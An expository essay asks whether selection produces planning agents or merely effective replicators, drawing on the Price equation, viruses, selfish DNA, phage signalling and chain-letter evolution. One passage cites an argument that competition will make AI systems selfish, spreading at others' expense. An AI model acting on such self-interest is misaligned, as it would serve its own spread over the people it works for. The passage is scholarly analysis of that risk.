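# Whether selection produces goal-directed agents or merely effective replicators

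## What replicators and goal-directed agents are

Natural selection is the process by which types that leave more descendants or copies become more common in a population. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but the same reasoning holds for anything that varies, multiplies and passes on its features, and later writers have applied it to ideas, institutions and computer programs. Some products of selection, including people, act to bring about results they foresee, while others only appear to.

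A goal-directed agent is a system that predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, ranks those outcomes and acts on the ranking. (Some writers call this a "consequentialist agent".) A chess player does this by working out how the opponent might answer each move, comparing the positions that could follow and picking the move that leads to the best one. A replicator is anything that some process copies and whose features affect how often the copying happens. A virus is a replicator that doesn't predict or compare outcomes. Cells copy it because of its chemistry, and earlier viruses with less suitable chemistry left fewer copies. The dispute is about when competition among replicators produces goal-directed agents, and when any simple pattern that spreads will do just as well.

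### The conditions for natural selection

The usual statement of what selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction).
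3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

While all three principles hold, the population will change. They require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so customs passed from parent to child would serve as well as genes. They do not even require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The "individuals" may be molecules, cells, whole populations or species.

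Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness need not be heritable for evolution by natural selection to occur. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects fertility. Counting offspring is also not quite enough to measure fitness, because the speed of reproduction matters. Suppose every individual splits into two, type A daily and type B every second day. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, but A multiplies by 2 per day and B by only √2, about 1.41, so A takes over. Fitness is therefore best understood as the expected number of viable copies or descendants that a type leaves over a given period, relative to its rivals.

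None of the conditions, in either the original or the repaired form, mentions a goal. Lewontin's second principle requires a difference in reproduction, but the difference could have any cause, such as foresight in one population or a thicker seed coat in another.

### Replicators and vehicles

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a more general term than "gene". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins described replicators as lasting a long time in the form of copies, producing many copies, and being copied accurately. Replicators don't all matter equally to evolution, since the DNA in a chicken's egg may have an endless line of descendants, while the DNA in a chicken's wing is not passed on to offspring.

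Dawkins distinguished replicators from vehicles, the relatively discrete things that house replicators and work to preserve and propagate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) gives the example of a herd of deer in which the swifter animals escape predators. The deer are the vehicles, and the genes that make them swift are the replicators. A host, by contrast, is an organism, person or machine whose resources a replicator uses to spread. A cell that makes copies of a virus is the virus's host, although the virus did not build it.

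The distinction matters because any planning happens in the vehicle. Genes do not plan, though some help build brains that do. Dawkins's essay *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982) says that wings are for flying and webs are for catching insects, but DNA is not "for" anything and "just is". The "selfish" in "selfish gene" means that alternative versions of a gene, which compete for the same place on a chromosome, can gain only at one another's expense, and does not imply a motive.

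Godfrey-Smith denies that selection needs replicators, if the word implies faithful copying. He requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation. This seems right, so the word has to have a loose meaning when it covers institutions or ideas, where copying accuracy (the chance that a copy, or one unit of it, is passed on without error) can be low.

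### The Price equation

From Lewontin's conditions it follows that a population will change, but not by how much. The amount comes from an equation that George Price, an American working in London, first published in a short paper, Price (1970). In the notation of Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, it is:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable feature of an individual, and w is the individual's fitness, taken here as its number of offspring. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average feature from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the feature leave more offspring and negative when they leave fewer. In the last term, Δz is the gap between a parent's value and the average value among its own offspring, and E is an average over all parents, with w giving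 more weight to those with more offspring. The equation splits the change in the average feature, multiplied by mean fitness, into a part due to selection and a part due to everything that alters the feature between parent and offspring.

The derivation is short. If type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the parents, its offspring make up a fraction qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next generation. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

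Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ

and the two sums are the covariance and the transmission term, each divided by w̄.

In a population of 100, half the members carry a trait (z = 1) and leave 3 offspring each, while the rest lack it (z = 0) and leave 1 each. Mean fitness is 2. The average of w times z is 1.5, the product of the two averages is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is the difference, 0.5. If the trait passes on perfectly, the second term is zero, so the average of z rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25 and the trait goes from 50% of the population to 75%. Counting the offspring gives the same result, since carriers leave 150 of the 200. If instead one in three of the carriers' offspring lacks the trait, the second term becomes 0.5 × 3 × (−1/3) = −0.5, which cancels the covariance. The trait then stays at 50%, although carriers still leave three times as many offspring as non-carriers.

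Price's equation does not depend on what the trait is or why its carriers have more offspring. The carriers might have planned to have more, or they might have been lucky, which biologists call drift. A second feature might have caused all the extra offspring, in which case the first is a correlated trait, one that changes under selection because it is tied to another that selection acts on. Price's example of selection outside genetics was a course that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. The same equation gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter the course and those who finish it.

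Critics have objected to this generality. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield say the equation amounts to a tautology and can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues liken it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical tautology, but defends it as a way of separating selection from everything else. Both sides can be right when it comes to agency. The equation shows exactly what a trait must do to spread, but it cannot show whether planning does this, because the fitness values in it have to be assumed or measured.

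### From fixed behaviour to planning

The trait z can be a colour or a growth rate, but it can also be a way of determining behaviour. These ways can be roughly ordered from simplest to most complex. The simplest is fixed behaviour, such as a burr hooking onto whatever fur brushes against it. The second is response to a cue, as when a thermostat closes a switch once the room cools below a set temperature. The third is learning from reward, as when a rat presses a lever more often after pressing it has produced food. The most complex is planning with a model of the world, in which a system works out what each available action would lead to before acting, as a chess program does when it searches through moves and replies.

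One way to tell the rungs apart is to change what an action leads to. Rewire the thermostat so that its switch turns on a cooler, and it will go on closing the switch while the room gets colder. Let the rat discover, away from the lever, that the food now makes it ill. If its pressing rests on past reward alone, it will press again when it returns, until fresh experience at the lever wears the habit down. A rat that predicts which food the lever will bring, and now ranks that food low, stops without another trial. (Real animals mix the two.)

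Only planning makes a system a goal-directed agent in the sense defined above. Consequences shape behavior at every level, but at the lower levels those consequences occurred in the past, during generations of selection or the animal's own trial and error. A planner can predict where an option would lead and reject it for that reason, even if neither it nor any ancestor has ever tried it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more generous test in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. The opponent could work from the computer's physics (the physical stance), from its program and the functions of its parts (the design stance), or by crediting it with goals and information and asking what the most rational move would be (the intentional stance). For the best chess computers of the day, only the intentional stance was practical.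 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to such a machine predicts its behaviour, not that it really has them.

Ascribing desires works for almost anything that selection has shaped. Dennett imagines explorers who find unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet. If the creatures evolved, the explorers can assume that they respond to common events in ways that favour survival and propagation, and can ascribe desires to them at once. If this is enough to make something an agent, selection produces agents more or less by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. The narrower definition belongs to the design stance, which considers a system's parts and their functions. Dennett mentions "consequence-testers" among the parts into which one might divide a chess computer. Under this definition, the question is whether any part of an organism or program tests consequences.

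The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha draws a related distinction between goals that an observer ascribes to an organism and goals that the organism itself represents. An ascribed goal is an as-if goal if it fits a thing because selection shaped that thing, whether or not the thing represents any purpose. The two kinds of goal can imply different behaviour in unusual circumstances. A small bird that feeds whatever chick is in its nest behaves as if its goal were to raise its own young. That goal predicts its behaviour well until a cuckoo lays an egg in the nest, because the bird will feed the cuckoo chick too. Even "maximising its own fitness" has limits as an as-if goal. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that mean fitness must rise under selection if there is no mutation, but that with appreciable mutation a type of high fitness can lose to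 a less fit one whose mutant offspring mostly remain viable.

Behaviour gives some evidence about which kind of goal is present. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. Citing the animal's goal connects facts that a physiological description would leave unconnected, whereas a thermostat reaches its goal in only one way, so a description of its switch leaves little out. But varied behaviour does not prove planning, since selection could also have produced a separate response to each cue.

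In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett credits Darwin and Alan Turing with discovering the possibility of "competence without comprehension". Selection produces efficient organisms without understanding anything, and a computer calculates without knowing what arithmetic is. Success at a task is therefore weak evidence of foresight. The phrase also applies to some goal-directed agents, such as a chess program that tests the consequences of moves without being conscious or understanding what chess is.

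### Self-interest in effect and in motive

"Self-interest" has a similar double meaning. Self-interest in effect is behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever causes the behaviour. Self-interest in motive is a system's represented aim of surviving, spreading or gaining for itself. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will make AI systems selfish. It adopts the behavioural sense and illustrates it with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow both. The fluke benefits at the ant's expense and need not intend anything.

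A selfish motive can also occur without replication. A miser who plans only for private gain and dies without children or imitators has spread nothing. Planning does not imply self-interest of either kind, since an agent can rank outcomes by how good they are for someone else.

"Selection rewards spread", "selection rewards self-interest" and "selection rewards agency" are therefore three different claims. The first is true almost by definition, though poor copying can cancel the gain. The second claims more, even if "self-interest" refers only to effects, because a type can spread without harming its rivals. In Lewontin's surplus broth, the faster strain increases its share while the slower one grows exactly as it would have grown alone. If "self-interest" refers to motives, something in the system must also represent the system's own gain. Selection rewards agency only where predicting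 and ranking outcomes leaves more copies than a less demanding mechanism would, after accounting for the extra resources that prediction and ranking require. A chess program that people copy because it wins would be an example, though its goal is checkmate, not more copies of itself.

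## Viruses and other genetic parasites

Viruses are the most familiar replicators that succeed without foresight. They are also parasites that depend on their hosts for part of the copying, and how much they depend on them affects what we can conclude from their success.

### How a cell copies a virus

Qβ is a virus that infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Its genome is a single strand of RNA, about 4,200 letters long, which encodes four proteins and sits inside a protein shell. Outside a cell, the virus is inert and drifts until a protein on its surface sticks to one of the hair-like tubes that some of these bacteria carry. The RNA then enters the cell. The cell's ribosomes, which build proteins from RNA instructions, read the viral RNA much as they read the cell's own and produce viral proteins.

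One of those proteins is part of an enzyme that copies RNA. It works only once it has joined three other proteins that the bacterium makes for its own use. The complete enzyme copies the viral strand into a complementary strand, then copies the complement into many new viral strands. Meanwhile, coat protein builds up and sticks to the RNA at the point where ribosomes start reading the gene for the copying enzyme, which stops production of the enzyme. Coat proteins also close around the finished strands to form new particles. Another viral protein blocks construction of the cell wall, so the cell bursts and releases the particles, often thousands of them.

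The bacterium supplies the energy, the building blocks, the ribosomes and three of the four proteins in the copying enzyme. Most of what the virus contributes is fixed behaviour, although the coat protein's effect on the enzyme gene is more like that of a thermostat. Other viruses have hundreds of genes and their own complete copying enzyme, but no known virus has its own ribosomes.

### Viroids and selfish DNA

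Viroids, which infect plants, rely even more on their hosts. The potato spindle tuber viroid is a closed loop of about 360 RNA letters with no shell and no genes for proteins. In the nucleus of a potato cell, an enzyme that normally transcribes the plant's DNA goes around the loop repeatedly, producing a long strand of complementary copies. The plant's enzymes copy that strand back into the viroid's sequence, cut the result into pieces one loop long and join the ends of each piece to make new loops. The viroid contributes only the shape into which its RNA folds. Selection can still act on viroids, because changing one letter can alter that shape and therefore the rate of copying.

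A transposable element is a stretch of DNA that can move or copy itself to new places in a genome without leaving the cell. *Epigenetic Deregulation of Transposable Elements Links Developmental Processes and Tumorigenesis* divides these elements into DNA transposons, which jump from one site to another as DNA, and retrotransposons, which spread by "copy/paste" through an RNA intermediate. Some elements depend on others. Alu, a human retrotransposon of about 300 letters, encodes no protein and spreads using enzymes encoded by a longer retrotransposon, LINE-1.

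Two papers in the same 1980 issue of *Nature* explained why genomes contain such sequences. Orgel and Crick (1980), in *Selfish DNA*, defined selfish DNA as DNA that spreads by making extra copies of itself within the genome and makes no specific contribution to the organism's phenotype (its body and behaviour). They wanted to explain why some lilies and salamanders have up to 20 times as much DNA as humans, since it seemed absurd that a salamander should need 20 times as many different genes.

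The companion paper, by Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, generalized the argument. In a passage reprinted in *Quote of the day* (White, 2012), they treat the cell as an environment in which DNA sequences replicate, mutate and evolve. The only selection that acts directly on a sequence is for survival inside cells. If a mutation can improve a sequence's survival there without affecting the organism, sequences with no function except self-preservation will "inevitably arise", and biologists need not look for a benefit to the organism.

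Selection within a genome favours any sequence that makes more copies of itself, while selection between organisms favours those with less useless DNA to maintain. The second effect is weak when the sequence is short. Orgel and Crick suppose, for the sake of argument, that extra DNA reduces fitness by the share of the genome it takes up. A sequence of 1,000 letters in a genome of a billion then reduces fitness by one part in a million, and competition between organisms would need several million generations to remove it. The loss becomes serious only when there is about as much selfish DNA as useful DNA. Orgel and Crick write that the organism "attempts" to limit the spread of selfish DNA and that the sequences "attempt" to subvert its controls; the quotation marks are theirs. In the terms used here, these are as-if goals.

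Many readers disliked the word "selfish". Eight months later Orgel, Crick and Sapienza, in a reply also titled *Selfish DNA*, suggested "parasitic DNA" instead, and relaxed the definition to allow small effects on the organism, good or bad. By their test, a repeated sequence is parasitic if it is common mainly because it spreads efficiently within genomes, and useful if it is common mainly because its carriers reproduce well. They also noted that a transposon that inserts itself at random may break a gene its host needs, so selection favours transposons that usually land between genes. Such a transposon behaves as if it aimed to spare its host, although it cannot represent one.

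Transposable elements make up about 1.4 billion of the 3.05 billion letters, or 46%, of the human genome assembled in *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022). The parts of genes that specify proteins take up less than 2%. Mutation has disabled most of the copies, so the 46% does not measure present activity. It also does not measure how much DNA is parasitic by the 1980 test. Orgel and Crick themselves expected organisms to find uses for some of this DNA, especially for switching genes on and off, and *Epigenetic Deregulation of Transposable Elements* calls it a misconception that these elements have no functional relevance. But uses that arose later do not explain how the elements first spread.

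### Phages that respond to cues

Many bacteriophages, or phages (viruses that infect bacteria), can multiply in two ways. In the lytic cycle, the phage makes new particles and the cell bursts, as with Qβ. In the lysogenic cycle, the phage's DNA joins the bacterium's chromosome and lies dormant, and the cell copies it whenever it divides. Biologists call the outcome a "decision". The best-studied case is lambda, another phage of *E. coli*. *Communication between viruses guides lysis-lysogeny decisions* (Erez, Steinberger-Levy and colleagues, 2017) reports that lambda's decision is partly random but also depends on the bacterium's nutritional state and on how many phages infect it together.

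Both conditions act through a viral protein called CII, which switches on the genes for dormancy. The bacterium's enzymes break CII down quickly in a well-fed cell, and the cell usually bursts. CII lasts longer in a starved cell, and when several phages enter together, each brings a copy of the gene that encodes it. Either way, enough CII may survive for dormancy to set in. Dormancy tends to help the phage in these conditions, because a starved cell yields few new particles and multiple infection usually means that uninfected bacteria are running out.

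Abedon (2017) points out in *Communication between Viruses Guides Lysis–Lysogeny Decisions* that biologists knew phage-infected bacteria communicate with each other before they discovered quorum sensing, the chemical signalling that lets bacteria respond to their own density. Erez and colleagues added an example in which the phage encodes both the signal and the receptor.

Researchers were looking for a chemical warning that infected bacteria might send to their neighbours. They infected cultures of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* with four different phages, filtered out the cells and particles, and added fresh bacteria to the remaining liquid before infecting them with the same phage. The liquid made no difference for three of the phages, but with the fourth, phi3T, far fewer of the fresh bacteria burst. The effect disappeared if the researchers treated the liquid with a protein-digesting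 enzyme or used bacteria that could not import short protein fragments. The active substance was a chain of six amino acids, encoded by the phage rather than the bacteria. With a synthetic version in the liquid, 48% of the bacteria carried dormant phage an hour after infection, compared with 18% without it.

The mechanism, which Erez and colleagues named "arbitrium" after the Latin for "decision", uses three phage genes. One encodes the signal, another encodes a receptor, and the third (*aimX*) inhibits dormancy. Early in an outbreak, when there is little signal, pairs of receptor molecules bind to the phage's DNA and switch *aimX* on, so the cell usually bursts. Each infection releases more signal, which reaches an effective concentration after three or four rounds. Bacteria take in the signal, and it binds to the receptors. The pairs then separate and leave the DNA, so *aimX* stays off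 and dormancy becomes more likely, though never certain. The signal of a related phage, spBeta, differs in three of its six amino acids, and neither phage responds to the other's signal.

The signal's concentration therefore tracks how many bacteria earlier phages have infected. *Timescales modulate optimal lysis–lysogeny decision switches and near-term phage reproduction* cites a model in which phages that signal outcompete those that do not, particularly once hosts become scarce.

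Lambda and phi3T both belong on the second rung of the ladder, response to a cue, although phi3T's behaviour varies with the prospects of its offspring. Phi3T responds to the signal only as a chemical. When Erez and colleagues added synthetic signal to cultures with about ten bacteria for every phage, fewer cells burst, even though these conditions should have favoured bursting. This alone does not rule out planning, because false information can also mislead a careful planner. The known mechanism is better evidence against planning. It contains a signal, a receptor that changes its pairing, and a gene that the receptor switches on. No part of it represents what would follow from bursting or from dormancy, so it cannot compare the two. Selection shaped the response over many earlier generations, in which phages with badly tuned receptors left fewer descendants. If a new strain of bacteria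 appeared in which dormant phages always died, phi3T would keep going dormant at the same signal level until mutation and selection changed the receptor.

A phage doesn't learn from reward. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) summarises a scheme of Dennett's in which phages would count as "Darwinian creatures", able to adapt only through natural selection. Some single cells, by contrast, can habituate. The pond-dwelling *Stentor coeruleus*, for example, stops responding to a harmless stimulus after enough repetitions. Barron and colleagues find that insects, whose brains feed the results of later processing back into earlier stages, can model the consequences of their actions in elementary ways.

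### Numbers, biomass and influence

Whether viruses are "winning" depends on what one counts. *Viral information* estimates that Earth has about 10³¹ virus particles, by multiplying an estimated 10³⁰ microbes by an average of ten viruses per cell. *Smaller Fleas* uses a lower baseline of 10³⁰. By either estimate, viruses are at least as numerous as all cells combined, and they outnumber people by more than 10²⁰ to one.

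The order is different by mass. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies into a census of living matter, measured in gigatons (billions of tonnes) of carbon. Plants come first, with 450 of the total of about 550 gigatons.

| | Viruses | Bacteria | All animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10³⁰ to 10³¹ particles | about 10³⁰ cells (with other microbes) | above 10²⁰, mostly nematode worms | about 8 billion |
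| Biomass (gigatons of carbon) | 0.2 | 70 | 2 | 0.06 |

Viruses drop from first place, or a tie for first, to third, behind animals. They may not even rank above humans, because Bar-On and colleagues give a twentyfold uncertainty for the virus figure.

Neither row measures fitness, which compares a type with its rivals. Viruses and humans are not rivals in that sense. When either population holds steady, each virus particle or person leaves one successor on average. Viruses are numerous largely because they are small and their hosts are plentiful.

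Ranking by control of resources gives a third order. Humans make up about one nine-thousandth of living matter, according to Caltech Magazine's *Earth in the Balance*, but humans and their livestock together weigh more than 20 times as much as all wild mammals. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild mammal mass has fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level, while total mammal mass has risen about fourfold because of people and their farm animals. Total plant biomass may have halved since civilisation began. Viruses kill enormous numbers of bacteria every day, but unlike humans they do not fence off land or choose which species will occupy it.

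Planners do best on this measure, and planning is plausibly part of the reason, since farming means giving up seed now for a harvest later. But the size of an effect is a poor guide to how much of it anyone planned. Hunters helped to wipe out many of the large land mammals, presumably without intending to. Over a longer period, bacteria may have had more influence than planners. Photosynthetic bacteria oxygenated the atmosphere more than two billion years ago, which changed the planet more than any planner has so far.

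Genetic parasites can also gain copies from their hosts' planning, without planning anything themselves. People carried the potato from the Andes to most of the world, and potato viroids travelled with it. Every child born adds another genome in which nearly half the DNA comes from transposable elements.

### What follows from the success of parasites

If success is measured by numbers, viruses show that a replicator can succeed without planning. Bacteria are arguably a better example, because their total mass is about 35 times that of all animals and most of them do not live as parasites of more complex organisms.

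Viruses are not evidence that selection prefers simplicity, or that a world of simple replicators would stay simple. Qβ can make do with four proteins because its host, *E. coli*, has thousands. When the environment supplies a function, selection tends to remove it from the replicator, as Sol Spiegelman found when he gave Qβ's RNA ready-made copying enzyme in a test tube. Outside the laboratory, Qβ can be copied only in a host cell, which has to be complex but does not have to plan.

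The earliest replicators had no cells to exploit, and copying errors would have limited the length of their genomes, but parasites may still have been one reason life became more complex. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* argues that parasites are inherent to replicator systems and so must have appeared in the "RNA world", a proposed early stage of life in which RNA both stored information and catalysed reactions. A molecule that copies other molecules will also copy some that do not help with copying. Compartments limit the damage, because a parasite can then ruin only the compartment it is in. Storing information in different molecules from those that catalyse reactions also helps, and the paper attributes the origin of DNA genomes partly to pressure from parasites.

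The evidence for this history comes mostly from models. In one simulation, from *On the Origin of DNA Genomes*, replicators evolved markedly higher copying activity with a separate class of parasites in the system than without one. This result undermines the assumption that simple replicators must remain as they are when left to compete, though a simulation cannot establish what happened some four billion years ago.

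Compartments, DNA and the defences that modern bacteria have evolved against phages add complexity without adding any ability to plan or predict. The most elaborate of these defences, CRISPR, stores fragments of DNA from past infections in the bacterium's chromosome, and the cell uses them to recognise and cut up matching phages later. This gives the bacterium a memory of particular phages, which its descendants inherit, but no way to work out what an unfamiliar one would do.

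## Chain letters, memes and chatbot personas that spread themselves

A chain letter is a text with instructions to copy it and send the copies to other people. Like a virus, it depends on a host for copying, but its host is a person who reads it and decides what to do. Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for ideas and messages that spread and change through communication much as genes do through reproduction. Chain letters are good evidence on how far memes evolve this way, because collectors can compare the written copies word by word.

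### The parts of a chain letter

The simplest chain letter would be the sentence "Copy me!" The psychologist Susan Blackmore recounts in *The Power of the Meme Meme* that Douglas Hofstadter discussed such "viral sentences" in a magazine column, and that his readers suggested stronger versions that added a curse for refusing or three wishes for obeying.

Chain letters sent by post used the same devices at greater length. One reached Vermont in March 1994, and *Nature* printed it that September in *The 'St Jude' mind virus*, by Goodenough and Dawkins (1994). The Paper Chain Letter Archive holds the text, *With Love All Things are Possible* (1994), which has fewer than 400 words. The letter contains an instruction to copy it 20 times and pass it on within 96 hours, a promise of good luck within four days, and several short stories about people who obeyed or did not. It also gives two places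 of origin, New England and Venezuela, because letters of this type descend from two older ones that somebody joined on a single page in about 1973.

In *Chain Letter Evolution*, Daniel VanArsdale (1998) used an archive of more than 900 letters to work out what each part of a letter contributes. The deadline plus about three days in the post gives a new generation of letters every week, which matches the dates that recipients wrote on some copies. The 1994 letter tells the reader three times not to send money. This instruction goes back to about 1939, a few years after money chain letters flooded the American post. Many people threw those letters away on sight, and the instruction let them see at a glance that this one was not asking for money.

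The stories do most of the promising and threatening. VanArsdale sorts them by the order of events and suggests which readers each kind would move:

| Story in the 1994 letter | Order of events | Reader likely to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Dias has his secretary make copies, then wins a lottery | Copying, then good luck | Someone waiting for a lottery draw |
| Welch receives a fortune but does not circulate the letter, and his wife dies | Good luck, then loss | Someone who has had good luck since the letter came |
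| Dobbit forgets the letter and loses his job, then makes copies and finds a better one | Bad luck, then copying and good luck | Someone who has missed the deadline and had bad luck |
| Fairchild throws the letter away and dies nine days later | Discarding, then death | Someone about to discard the letter |

Stories like Fairchild's may be true. VanArsdale estimates that over 25 years a quarter of a billion English-speaking adults each threw away about six of these letters in disbelief, or 1.5 billion letters. The chance that a given American dies on a given day is about 0.000024, so in roughly 36,000 of those cases the reader would have died exactly nine days after throwing the letter away. A rumour about one such death could have supplied the story.

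In a fifth story, a woman in California puts off retyping a faded copy, has expensive car problems, finally types the letter and gets a new car. Photocopies of photocopies become hard to read after about 15 generations, so a letter lasts only if somebody occasionally retypes it, which the story encourages. However, the car trouble may do more to help the letter spread than the retyping, since many people who miss the deadline will soon have a repair bill of their own. VanArsdale's sample was too small to tell whether letters with the story were more legible.

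These explanations of individual stories are educated guesses. The dates in the archive are firmer evidence that content affects spread, because whole families of letters disappear soon after a new feature arrives. VanArsdale shows that a small advantage is enough to cause this. Suppose five readers in every hundred each send out 20 copies, so that 100 new letters replace the 100 received. A version that persuades one more reader in a hundred produces 120. With a week per generation, its numbers double every 27 days, and 20 original copies become about 26 million after 18 months. Meanwhile, the older version declines, because people who have just complied with one chain letter tend to throw away the next.

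Something similar happened repeatedly. Around 1979 someone added a postscript ending with "It Works", and according to VanArsdale, every letter of the dominant American type after 1983, including the one in *Nature*, descends from that letter. Its descendants number over two billion. The postscript was probably responsible for the letter's success, but the rest of the letter's contents spread with it. VanArsdale calls such features "riders", and here they are called correlated traits.

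### A family tree from 33 letters

The physicist Charles Bennett collected chain letters as a hobby. *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 2003) analysed 33 English-language letters from 1980 to 1995. They averaged about 2,000 characters, roughly the length of a gene. Across the 33 letters there were 15 different titles, 23 names for an office employee mentioned in the text, and 25 names for the supposed original author.

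Biologists often compare genes by lining up their matching sections. This failed on the letters, because two of them had sentences in a different order and because short letters, which have less room for differences, looked more closely related than they were. Bennett and colleagues turned to file compression instead. A compression program shortens a file by removing repetition, so two letters with much text in common take up less space when the program compresses them together than when it compresses them separately. If C(A) is the compressed size of letter A, and C(AB) the size of A and B compressed together, their relatedness is

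R(A, B) = [C(A) + C(B) − C(AB)] / C(AB)

If each letter compresses to 800 units and the pair to 1,000, their relatedness is (1,600 − 1,000)/1,000, or 0.6. Scores range from 0 for letters with nothing in common to 1 for identical letters. A second program built a tree from the scores for all the pairs. The researchers had to choose the tree's root, and placed it near one of the oldest letters.

The mutations in the chain letters resemble those in genes. The parts needed for copying never changed, while unfamiliar names, in which a typist could not spot a mistake, changed most. Carlo Dadditt, for example, also appears as Craduit, Dabbitt and Depot. In the older letters, General Welch "lost his life" and had received money "before his death". In later ones, he "lost his wife" and received the money "before her death". Either change alone would have made the story nonsensical. One letter combined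 features from two separate branches, apparently because its typist had two letters to hand. This is the equivalent of horizontal transfer in bacteria.

Bennett and colleagues considered the tree almost perfect because letters with the same distinctive feature were nearly always grouped together. *Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, gives reasons to doubt this. A shared feature is evidence that two lines belong together only if it arose after they split from the rest, but compression counts every similarity, including text that all the letters inherited from their common ancestor. The post's network of the same similarity scores was not very tree-like, although several distinct groups remained.

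VanArsdale checked the tree against a larger collection of 181 letters and found it surprisingly accurate for close relatives. One of the deeper branches was probably wrong. It showed a title about kissing someone you love evolving from a title about love making all things possible. The larger collection contains an untitled letter from 1983 that is nearly identical to the letters with those titles, so people probably added the two titles separately. That the letters descend from one another is well established, even though parts of this tree are uncertain.

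### Copied posts on Facebook

Collections of chain letters contain only the letters that someone kept. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) used nearly complete records of posts that Facebook users copied from their friends between April 2009 and October 2011, before a "share" button made exact copying automatic. The sample contained 4,087 memes, or families of similar texts, posted more than 460 million times in total. It consisted mostly of English posts with an instruction such as "copy and paste", and each family had at least one version with 100 copies. The results therefore show how successful self-copying texts behave, but reveal little about ideas in general.

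One family of memes began with the sentence "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and ended with a request to post it as one's status for the rest of the day. People made over 470,000 copies of one version. Adamic and colleagues compared each post with those of the user's friends and found that 11% of copies introduced a change. At this rate, the chance that a text survives ten successive copyings unchanged is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%. Only a handful of memes changed in more than half of their copies, and those were mostly games that asked people to add something, such as their children's weights at birth.

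A few versions of each meme had enormous numbers of copies, while most had very few. The Yule process, a model without selection, reproduces this pattern. In it, every existing post is equally likely to be the next one copied, and a fixed fraction of copies contain a mutation. When mutation is rare, the share of versions with exactly y copies approaches 1/[y(y + 1)], so half of all versions appear once, a sixth appear twice, and one in a hundred appears 100 times or more. The largest memes fitted this distribution closely. Most mutations therefore seem to have been neutral, and much of the difference in popularity was due to drift.

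Selection acted on some phrases. Within the same meme, versions that contained "see how many people" had 2.85 times as many copies on average as versions without it, and "paste if you agree" had a similar effect. A taunt that most readers won't copy the text, but a better few will, appeared in 144 memes. Versions with the taunt averaged 10.98 copies, against 7.05 overall. In 102 of those memes, the person who introduced the taunt had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had done so. Versions that had accidentally picked up the labels of Facebook's own buttons were a quarter as popular as others. Nobody assigned the phrases at random, so the ratios may partly reflect other differences between versions.

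The health-care meme also adapted to different readers. People who posted the original leaned liberal, averaging −0.87 on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Those who posted a parody about people who cannot afford beer averaged 0.22, and those who posted a version against "Obamacare" averaged 0.96. Adamic told the University of Michigan, in *Facebook memes can evolve like genes*, that the parallel with biology was convincing in several ways but that memes might not evolve exactly as genes do.

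### Whether people copy ideas or reconstruct them

In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that two cultural items can be very similar and causally linked without one having inherited its form from the other. One person's yawn sets off another's, for example, and the two look alike, but the second person already knew how to yawn. Much of culture may work like this. Someone who retells a joke usually remembers the point and makes up the wording again, filling the gaps from knowledge the listeners share.

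If so, a joke can remain recognisable for generations although nobody copies it accurately, because people change it back towards forms that human minds find natural. Sperber and others call this "cultural attraction". *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) treats culture as a population of items whose frequencies change over time, but argues that this process involves selection only in certain circumstances.

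Chain letters seem to provide those circumstances. In one branch of the family, the death in General Welch's story comes 51 days after he receives the letter instead of six, probably because a typist misread a faded "six". No reader would come up with 51 just from knowing roughly how chain letters go. The number appears in many letters because people copied it, as they did the garbled names. Letters also meet Lewontin's other conditions for selection, since they vary and some versions produce more copies than others.

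The same records contain examples of what Sperber describes. Typists who changed "his death" to "her death" restored the sense of the story. On Facebook, a game that asked people to add their place of birth produced many identical posts from people who came from the same large cities and had not copied one another. Even in this unusually favourable material, researchers have to trace descent before treating similarity as inheritance. Most culture is not copied mechanically. A contributor to the *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* describes online sharing as "strongly preservative" transmission, which suggests that results from Facebook should apply better to retweets than to folk tales or customs.

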